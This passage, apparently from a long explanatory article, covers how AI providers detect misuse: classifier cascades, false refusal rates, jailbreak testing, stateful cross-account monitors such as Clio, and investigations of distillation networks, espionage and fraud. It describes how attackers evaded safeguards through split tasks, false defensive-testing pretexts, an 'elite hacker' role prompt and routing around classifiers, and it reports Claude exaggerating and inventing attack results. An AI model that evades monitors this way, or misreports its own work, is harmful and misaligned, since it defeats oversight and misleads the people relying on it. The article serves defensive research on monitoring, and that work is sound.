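Suppose a second check examines only the flagged exchanges, with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate. It confirms 855 of the 950 true flags and about 1,000 of the 100,000 false ones. Precision rises to about 46 per cent, but overall recall falls to 85.5 per cent, so 145 harmful exchanges get through instead of 50.

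This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, which is probably not quite true. If one classifier wrongly flags a harmless text, another may well do the same, especially if both were trained on the same examples. If the second check confirmed 10 per cent of the false flags, about 10,000 would remain and precision would be only 8 per cent. Recall, however, could be higher than 85.5 per cent, because when an exchange is harmful enough for one check to detect easily, the other will probably detect it too.

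Providers try to make their checks differ. OpenAI, for example, trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than their probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, though, so the result does not show that a probe and a classifier make different mistakes about harmless text.

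Real systems also set the first check much looser than in the example. Anthropic's probe would send 5.5 million of the 100 million exchanges to the second classifier. A loose first check misses few harmful exchanges, but the second classifier then has to do most of the sorting.

Even when the final refusal rate is very low, most refusals can be mistakes. At 0.05 per cent, Anthropic's system would stop 50,000 of the 100 million exchanges. If only 1,000 of the 100 million were harmful, at least 49,000 of the stopped exchanges would be harmless. This is why Kramár and colleagues counted a false flag on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack when they chose their thresholds. They gave false flags on security questions less weight than missed attacks.

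### Harmless requests that the classifiers refuse

That choice places more of the burden on people who work in sensitive fields, because dual-use requests look alike whatever the motive. A defender who wants to prove that a flaw is real may send the same prompt as an intruder who wants to exploit it, and a classifier can only assess the text.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in its system card for GPT-5, arguing that a yes-or-no boundary is poorly suited to biology and cybersecurity because a general answer may be safe when a detailed one is not. The company therefore trained the model to give the most helpful answer its policy allows, a method it calls safe completion. Real-time classifiers are less flexible because they must either allow an answer or block it.

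The effect on security work can be drastic. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4 per cent of test tasks asking for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw can be used, when it ran with standard access, and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue, a form of trusted access for defenders. Defenders without that access lose a tool they use to decide which flaws to fix first.

Anthropic has accepted more false refusals in its most capable models. In its September 2026 card covering Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model has greater cyber capabilities, and that the classifiers will still block some harmless or borderline uses. These classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

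Claude Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85 per cent less often than Fable's, according to *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the model's card. One reason is that Opus 5's classifiers let users analyse source code but not search for vulnerabilities in binaries, the compiled form in which most software is sold. This may work as a rough test of motive, since defenders usually have their own source code and intruders often do not.

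False refusals can fall much more heavily on some subjects than on others. In a small test in June 2026, an anonymous tester, seconds0, gave 120 ordinary exam questions to Fable 5, which blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology, and none on computer security. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Nobody has confirmed the result, and Anthropic has since adjusted the safeguards. Still, a biology teacher could be refused every day while the average refusal rate across all traffic stayed close to zero.

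### The gaps that testers keep finding

Skilled testers have repeatedly found ways past these systems. Paid testers in Anthropic's programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier system, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

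OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Before releasing Astra, it searched for them, found new ones that produced help with developing exploits, and added countermeasures. Four outside companies then found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, although they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. Their result is stronger evidence than a test with ordinary access would be, but it covers only the methods the companies tried in the time they had.

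Developers can fix the vulnerabilities that testers find without knowing how many remain. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, testers including the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI found vulnerabilities, which the company fixed. ailabwatch points out that it was still unclear how hard the next one would be to find. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones.

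An imperfect classifier can still make misuse harder, because the methods that get past it often make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such methods to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. Because the loss varied so much, they expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

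In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single dangerous answer than about repeated requests, because it believes an attacker would need help with many steps. Each request gives the classifiers another chance to catch the attacker. But a classifier that scores each exchange separately can still miss a project spread over several sessions or accounts.

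## Detecting misuse across conversations and accounts

When a user asks Claude to click a button on a web page, the request may be part of a website test or a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The exchange looks the same either way, and only the user's other requests show which it is. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues use this example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* to explain why Anthropic needed more than classifiers that check each exchange on its own.

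Such classifiers can also miss a break-in that someone has split into small, innocent-looking tasks. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 campaign against thirty targets, which Anthropic identified by combining evidence from separate sessions. To connect sessions, a provider needs a stateful monitor, which keeps a memory across messages, sessions or accounts.

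### How weak flags add up

A signal that is nearly worthless once can become strong evidence when it recurs. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 users is malicious, and that a weak flag is 20 times likelier to come from a malicious user than from an ordinary one. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest to apply with odds:

- Odds after n flags = odds before × 20ⁿ
- Chance that the user is malicious = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

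| Independent flags on one user | Odds that the user is malicious | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99,999 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 20 to 99,999 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 400 to 99,999 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 8,000 to 99,999 | about 7% |
| 4 | 160,000 to 99,999 | about 62% |
| 5 | 3,200,000 to 99,999 | about 97% |

A user with one flag is still probably not malicious, because malicious users are so rare. Three flags might justify a closer look, and after a fourth the user is more likely malicious than not.

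The calculation holds only if all the flags belong to one person. If the malicious user sends the four requests from four accounts that the provider cannot connect, each account has one flag and a 0.02 per cent chance of being malicious. The provider can also mistake many people for one. With ten thousand end users, each with a 1 per cent chance of triggering a weak flag, the travel company's account would collect about a hundred flags even if none of those users were malicious.

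The flags also have to be independent, meaning that one false flag on an ordinary user doesn't make another more likely. Often they aren't independent. For example, a virology student whose coursework triggers a biology classifier on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday with the same coursework. If all four flags have one cause, the last three add no evidence and the chance stays at 0.02 per cent. Flags from different kinds of monitor are usually closer to independent than repeated flags from one classifier on one topic.

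Finally, the provider has to count the sessions that triggered nothing. Suppose the flag fires on 1 per cent of an ordinary user's sessions and 20 per cent of a malicious user's. Over 400 sessions, the ordinary user would trigger about four flags and the malicious user about 80, so four flags in 400 sessions are evidence that the user is harmless.

### Catching harm at the right moment

A stateful monitor may store only the current conversation. Even that is useful for monitoring agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as email or a web browser. The harmful step may come dozens of messages into the transcript, so the monitor has to determine when to intervene as well as whether to.

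In October 2026, Oxford researchers Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested this ability in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They assembled about 6,200 agent transcripts and ran 17 monitor configurations on them. In some transcripts, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. In others, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or other outside text, and the agent reads and obeys it. This attack is called prompt injection, and the user is usually its victim.

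For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one example, the agent drafts an email designed to steal passwords at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the passwords, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so the window runs from message 25 to message 68. Flagging the transcript at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, while a flag at message 71 could still lead to a ban but would come after the attacker had the data.

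The researchers compared the monitors by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. AUC is convenient for comparing monitors because it does not depend on where the provider sets the threshold or on how rare misuse is. But it does not measure when a monitor raises a flag, so they also measured recall and timing while letting each monitor flag at most 10 per cent of harmless transcripts.

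These are the results for three designs, all run on the same Google model, Gemma 4:

| What the monitor judges | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: recall | Split tasks: first flag in window | Injection: AUC | Injection: recall | Injection: first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | Could not meet the budget | Could not meet the budget |
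| The agent's latest action, with the conversation as context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Passages that a model first extracts from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The content-based monitor did no better than chance on injected instructions, probably because the harmless transcripts in the test also contain the injected instruction. The agent refuses it in those transcripts, so only the agent's behaviour distinguishes them from the harmful ones. A monitor that judges the agent's actions can use that difference.

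Timing was much worse on split tasks. The best monitor placed its first flag inside the window half the time, and nearly all its failures were flags that came too early. Pramod and colleagues give such flags no credit, which is strict for a provider that wants to stop a malicious user. In 20 of the 21 early flags they inspected, the conversation already contained something harmful, and blocking at that point would have prevented the rest. But a provider that acts this early has weaker evidence, often a preparatory step that a harmless user might also take. When the researchers allowed flags up to four messages before the window, the share with acceptable timing rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

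The monitors also had trouble with refusals. The researchers copied harmful transcripts and changed them so that the agent refuses at the point where it would have started to cause harm. With most of the underlying models, action-based monitors still flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of these copies. These flags are errors under the benchmark's rules, since the agent did nothing harmful. A provider might still want some of them, because a user who attempts a forbidden task may try again.

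All the transcripts are synthetic. One model wrote every agent message and simulated every tool, and other models labelled where harm begins on split tasks. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in 67.5 per cent of them. The budget is also generous, at 200 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse (0.05 per cent).

### Summaries of summaries

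A click farm or spam operation may span hundreds of separate conversations, far more text than a language model can read at once. Anthropic therefore shortened the text in two stages, a method Sumers and colleagues call hierarchical summarization. The company built the system to protect computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer.

In the first stage, a model summarises each exchange, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user seemed to want, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language. Hundreds of summaries fit into one prompt, so in the second stage a model reads them together, usually all from a single user, and writes a report on the kinds of activity and the harm they might do. The report cites representative exchanges so that a reviewer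 can check its conclusions against the originals. The model also assigns a level of harm, which determines what people review first.

A summary preserves information that a score discards. For example, a classifier might score each of a thousand advertisement clicks at 0.02. Adding up those scores would not reveal a click farm, but short descriptions of the clicks would. Anthropic also instructs the model to flag plainly harmful activity that is not on its list of harms. This instruction led the system to find attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

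Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries with the original exchanges and rated 96 per cent accurate enough to judge harm and 98 per cent complete enough. These figures cover only the first stage. Second-stage reports are harder to grade because they contain inferences about a whole pattern of use, so reviewers read a random sample of the user's prompts as well as the ones the report cites. The random sample matters because a report that is wrong about a user will probably cite the exchanges that support the error.

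Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Anthropic found with the system was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. That may mean there was little misuse of an early and clumsy feature, but it can't show how much misuse the system missed.

### Clio and the search for similar conversations

A report on one user still misses a click farm that spreads its clicks across many accounts, with only a few from each. To find it, a provider has to look for similar behaviour in different accounts. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) was an early system for doing this.

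Clio first has a model describe each conversation, for example by its topic. It then turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means uses these embeddings to sort the conversations into clusters. It starts with a set of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. A model gives each cluster a title and a summary, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that staff can browse from broad subjects to narrow ones.

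Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects the researchers knew, it identified the right broad category 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

Anthropic uses Clio both for research on how people use Claude and for enforcement, with different privacy rules for each. In research, Clio discards clusters that come from only a few accounts or contain private information. In enforcement, it skips both filters, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic includes some API traffic in enforcement runs but leaves out certain customers, such as trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

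The safety runs exposed several networks. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the usage policy, but Anthropic concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic does not usually close an account over one such violation, but it closed these because they were coordinated. Simple text matching would have missed several of these networks, because their wording varied while the meaning stayed the same.

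Clio can also reveal mistakes in other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was and compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's classifiers. The ratings and flags mostly matched, but the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of explicit text. The comparison treats the model's rating as correct, so it would not detect an error that both systems make.

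The method depends on repetition, so a single request for help with a weapon does not form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding such cases.

### Comparing accounts during an attack

Clio analyses past conversations, so it may find an operation only after the harm is done. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that compares accounts as requests arrive. Regrouping every past conversation for each new request would take too long, so their system keeps a running set of clusters and compares the new request only with the centre of each.

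An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then places the request in the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if nothing is close. Every cluster stores its most suspicious requests, whichever accounts they came from. A second language model runs only if the new request scores high or the cluster holds enough suspicious requests from other sessions. It compares the new request with the stored ones to determine whether they belong to the same attack. About 99 per cent of traffic passes with almost no added delay.

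The researchers tested the system on simulated traffic that mixed ordinary coding and web tasks with cyber attacks, each split across several accounts. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
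| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30 per cent earlier, before they reached their most harmful stages. It helped against ordinary jailbreaks too. In a two-month exercise, testers looking for a jailbreak tried variants of the same idea across successive sessions, and the monitor could compare these attempts even when the testers changed accounts.

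These results support the idea more than they support deploying this system. Its false-positive rate of 1.47 per cent is about 30 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse. Real misuse is also far rarer than 1 conversation in 100, and Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. With more traffic, each cluster contains more harmless requests that resemble the attacker's.

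### Networks of accounts that copy a model

Providers can link accounts by clustering similar content. They can also use payment details, network addresses and timing, and have described this most fully in cases of model copying, where someone trains a model on another model's answers. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude.

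Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

The accounts were detectable because their prompts were so similar. Hundreds of accounts sent thousands of variations on one prompt, for example asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and all the variations exercised the same narrow skill. Anthropic lists three typical signs: huge volume in a few subjects, repetitive structure, and a focus on whatever is most valuable for training a model.

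To work out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Other companies in the industry had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. The evidence differed from case to case:

- DeepSeek's accounts sent more than 150,000 exchanges in synchronised bursts and shared payment methods. Anthropic says that metadata led it to particular researchers.
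- Moonshot's hundreds of accounts were of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. They sent more than 3.4 million exchanges, and the metadata matched the public profiles of senior employees.
- MiniMax's accounts sent more than 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic noticed them while the copying was still going on. When it released a new Claude model, nearly half the traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

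Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies had reached it through unauthorised resellers. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It replaced each banned account with a new one and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers. In response, Anthropic says it built tools to look for coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and now shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

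These remain one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic describes its evidence but has not published the underlying records, and it uses the case to argue for export controls it already supported. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic can establish the scale of the traffic more easily than the identity of the people behind it, because it can count requests in its own logs.

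*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a later report from Google about a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, and a later advisory from US government agencies about industrial-scale copying. It also describes two operations from a report that Anthropic published in September 2026. The larger made more than 151 million exchanges in three months through over 3,500 accounts, which Anthropic linked because they all used one fixed prompt. The other passed on almost 300,000 requests from real customers in ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account sent about six requests a day, so neither its volume nor its content would have stood out.

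### When accounts cannot be linked

Attackers can hide their payment details and network addresses, leaving the provider with only their requests. Khilar examined how much a monitor could still learn from these by adding simulated copying campaigns to real chatbot conversations. Khilar found that a campaign shows up only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. Ordinary users can also look coordinated. For example, hundreds of students may ask about the same problem before a deadline, or a company's software may send one template from several accounts.

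The best monitors caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent of weeks. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none. But the copying accounts made up 14 to 50 per cent of all accounts in these tests. When they made up 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable. The monitors also could not distinguish copying from legitimate testing. When a few accounts worked through a standard set of maths questions, as a customer comparing models might, they often set off the alarm as readily as a copying campaign did.

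Content and account data work better together than separately. When the provider already knew 30 per cent of the accounts in a network, Khilar could find nearly all the rest from their requests, although the test assumed that the provider knew the network's size.

Without reliable links between accounts, a provider has to guess which ones belong together. A cautious rule leaves an attacker's accounts separate, so their flags are never counted together. A looser rule might join all accounts that share a network address. Four students at one university, each with a single false flag, would then look like one person with four flags and a 62 per cent chance of being malicious, and the provider could end up blocking four harmless users.

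Research on tasks split across several requests points to the same limit. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that keeping a memory of each user's requests helps if the provider can trace the requests to that user, but that attackers can still force the provider to accept many more false flags. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that when a provider cannot link an attacker's requests, and harmless users send similar requests in similar ways, stronger blocking necessarily stops more harmless requests.

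More reliable links would ease this trade-off. Customers can attach an identifier for each end user, which provides some of these links, and identity checks on new accounts can provide more. A provider can also use a looser rule for choosing which accounts to examine than for choosing which to block. Anthropic's staff investigate the accounts in a Clio cluster before taking action, because the cluster may include people who have broken no rule.

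## Human review and investigation after a flag

When a monitor flags an exchange or a group of accounts, the provider still has to find out whether anyone has done something wrong. Most flags are false, and people read slowly, so the order in which they review flags matters. Suppose a reviewer has time for one more case. One flag has a 60 per cent chance of being advertising spam, and another has a 2 per cent chance of being a plan to spread a disease. The reviewer should read the second because the possible harm is much greater.

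### From the queue to a decision

On Azure, Microsoft scores suspicious patterns partly by how urgent they are and how they are developing. It may then run a second automated check on only a sample of the flagged exchanges. When a case reaches an employee, they follow written guidelines to confirm or correct the label.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT conversations that may involve violence. A flag can come from a classifier, a reasoning model, a blocklist or hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. A trained reviewer then examines the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review.

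OpenAI sends cases with signs of serious real-world harm to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI also considers at this stage whether to contact the police. Most cases end earlier, with a dismissal or a ban, and the first reviewers may be able to impose a ban themselves. Al-Sibai, in Futurism, quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that a "small team" reviews users who plan to harm others and has the authority to close accounts.

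In June 2026, AWS described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated, although its later terms for the Fable models allow human review. When the system finds a possible violation, AWS emails the customer to ask how they use the service, and it may suspend customers who do not reply. This lets an honest customer clear up a false flag, but if AWS staff are not allowed to read the prompts, they cannot check them against the reply to catch a customer who invents an explanation.

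Microsoft also lets customers explain themselves, except when the abuse is severe or recurring. In these descriptions, none of the three companies says when lawyers or senior managers take over a decision, how many flags its reviewers handle, how long they spend on each, or how often appeals succeed.

### What a reviewer can tell from the text

Reviewers have more context than a classifier, but they often lack the information needed to decide a case. Anthropic's report on its investigations, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), describes a researcher who used Claude to collect and redesign molecules from animal venoms. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the collection also included molecules that cause paralysis, and the same method could improve either kind. Anthropic concludes that it cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly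 technical fields like this one.

Sometimes users do not know what their work is for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic science or defence work. If a reviewer had asked them what an experiment was for, they would have given the wrong answer without meaning to mislead.

Reviewers also have trouble recognising when a fictional character is part of a real fraud. A China-based studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. No single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it, so a reviewer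 who read one conversation could reasonably have dismissed it as harmless fiction.

In cybersecurity cases, reviewers often can't tell from the prompt whether a system's owner hired the user to test it by breaking in, though the owner could confirm this. Even real evidence of security work can mislead reviewers. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, claimed to have collected bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. According to Anthropic, the attacker had extorted the same companies.

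The name on an account may be equally misleading. For example, another ShinyHunters attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks. But people sometimes reveal in conversation what they hid when signing up. Iranian propagandists registered with foreign phone numbers and used virtual private networks (VPNs) to disguise their location, but repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their job was.

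### From one account to a whole operation

A reviewer who examines one account mainly has to decide whether its user broke the rules. A threat investigator starts from a lead, such as a flag or a tip, and searches for everyone involved. Investigators on Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team do this by linking related accounts and looking for evidence outside the company's logs.

Investigators need outside evidence because a provider sees only the part of an operation that uses its model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such operations usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's investigators therefore compare users' conversations with public activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that they found online behaviour matching tactics one user had described.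 OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes another case, in which they connected accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups after seeing the users post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups.

In one Anthropic investigation, a wider search revealed a network whose individual requests to Claude might have passed for routine editing. On 11 September 2025, several news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. About 70 seemingly independent sites turned out to share the same hosting arrangement, and Anthropic linked them to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, many of them real news stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant.

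A wider search also brings in accounts that look innocent. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. A reviewer who saw those eight separately would probably have cleared them all. Reviewers can also wrongly suspect people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

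### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

The best-known investigation of this kind concerns GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group's attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

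The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside their own software, which split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate when viewed separately. They also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing and carrying out an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

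The defensive-testing story worked until the sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September 2025. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which no human team could match. Anthropic does not explain which monitor raised the flag or what threshold the activity crossed.

Over the next ten days, investigators traced the campaign and banned accounts as they found them. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, but the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports in its account of a later congressional hearing that Anthropic detected it within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. If so, the last ban came up to about 24 days after the first attack, though the attackers were losing accounts during the final ten.

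Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers directed Claude to search one technology company's databases, extract data and pick out what was valuable. They also appear to have passed their access to other teams after the initial break-ins, and closing the Claude accounts would not have removed that access.

An investigator could not tell from the transcripts alone how much damage the group had done. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. Anyone who believed those claims would have overcounted the group's successes.

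### A blocked grant application

In a more recent case, in May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request to Claude for help with a grant application about the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The researchers proposed to find mutations that made the virus spread more easily or escape the immune system, and to select the most harmful variants in live animals. Such work could help with vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous.

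The application presented the project as civilian, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's reviewers therefore asked for a threat investigation, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. The investigation found a much larger operation, which the reviewers would have missed if they had relied on the block alone.

Investigators found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a zero-retention service to conceal the content. But its developers also used Claude through unauthorised resellers and fake accounts, which zero retention did not cover. They called the researchers customers and complained, in effect, that the safety classifiers were bad for business.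 They had built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the associated accounts before the end of May and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were using the platform again through ordinary subscriptions under new identities, and the researchers still had access through zero-retention partners.

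Claude wrote much of the code that redirected biology requests to more permissive models, after the developers described the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit later research documents, in which the researchers described their changes to the virus as a loss of biological function. Anthropic does not claim that they meant to cause harm, and it reports no release or injury. The case is stronger evidence of an organised effort to evade controls than of a weapons programme.

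### Cases that outsiders noticed first

The crucial lead in the breach of several Mexican government agencies came from another company. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) reports that hackers used Claude, and at times ChatGPT, to steal 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data between December 2025 and January 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, published research on the attack on 25 February.

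In *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Schneier relays Gambit's account that the attacker told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker. Gambit says Claude first warned about malicious intent but later complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* reports that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts and, in a statement quoted by Claims Journal (2026), thanked Gambit for getting in touch.

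The two companies' monitors may have flagged some of the activity, but they did not stop the attacker before the theft from the Mexican agencies. Claude's early objection might have served as a warning, but the ban came in February, after the theft.

Outsiders can also give a provider its first lead on fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around Poipet, Cambodia, that OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for fake romances, investment schemes and gambling sites. They also pretended to be police officers and told people to pay fines for invented crimes.

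The scammers contacted people on WhatsApp, among other services, so WhatsApp could see activity that OpenAI could not. OpenAI could see the messages being prepared, but a request to translate an affectionate message is usually innocent. After receiving the tip, OpenAI found and banned a coordinated network of accounts. The scammers' conversations suggested hundreds of targets, and some mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses. Other conversations referred to debts, detention and attempts to escape, so some of the people running the scams may have been victims of trafficking.

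AI companies also pass leads to one another. After OpenAI warned Anthropic about users who had returned to OpenAI's platform following earlier enforcement, Anthropic found an account that mass-produced political posts in Kenya.

### How long detection takes

The dates that providers publish are often too vague to measure how quickly they act. The four main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Misuse began | What gave it away | When the provider acted | Known harm before the bans |
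|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Around early September 2025, based on the SANS Institute's account | Sustained activity | Detection in mid-September, then bans over ten days | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |
| Chikungunya research platform | Not published | A blocked grant application | Detection and bans in May 2026 | No release or injury reported |
| Mexican government breach | December 2025 | Research by Gambit Security | Bans by the time of press reports on 25 February 2026 | Theft of 150 gigabytes of data |
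| Cambodian scam network | Not published | A tip from WhatsApp | Bans in 2026, before August | Possibly hundreds of people targeted, with unverified losses |

The SANS Institute considers two weeks fast for a campaign as complex as GTG-1002, but notes that the attackers could use Claude throughout that time. Anthropic describes a longer case, in which a French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist mixed the requests with those of the keys' real owners and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

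These delays are long compared with the attacks. In one ShinyHunters break-in, the attackers stole large amounts of data within hours of first gaining access. In another, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that needs two weeks to detect a campaign like this can protect only the later targets.

The same delay can matter less for propaganda, because an operator has to build websites and find an audience before it has any effect. Anthropic says it often sees influence operations while people are still setting them up, and that most of the content it found attracted few real readers. In June 2026 it also closed the account of a commercial surveillance project that was still in its pilot stage, before it saw any evidence of use against real targets.

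### Which cases become public

Published cases show that a type of misuse happens and what traces it can leave, but not how common it is, because providers choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The September report, which covers a partly overlapping period, describes only about half a dozen cyber operations in any detail. One operation can involve many accounts, but most of those bans probably never became a public case study.

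OpenAI (2025) reported that it had disrupted and publicly described more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. This count measures OpenAI's investigations and publishing, so it could rise even if misuse were falling. An average detection time based on these cases would be misleading for the same reason, and it would also leave out undetected operations, which may have lasted longest.

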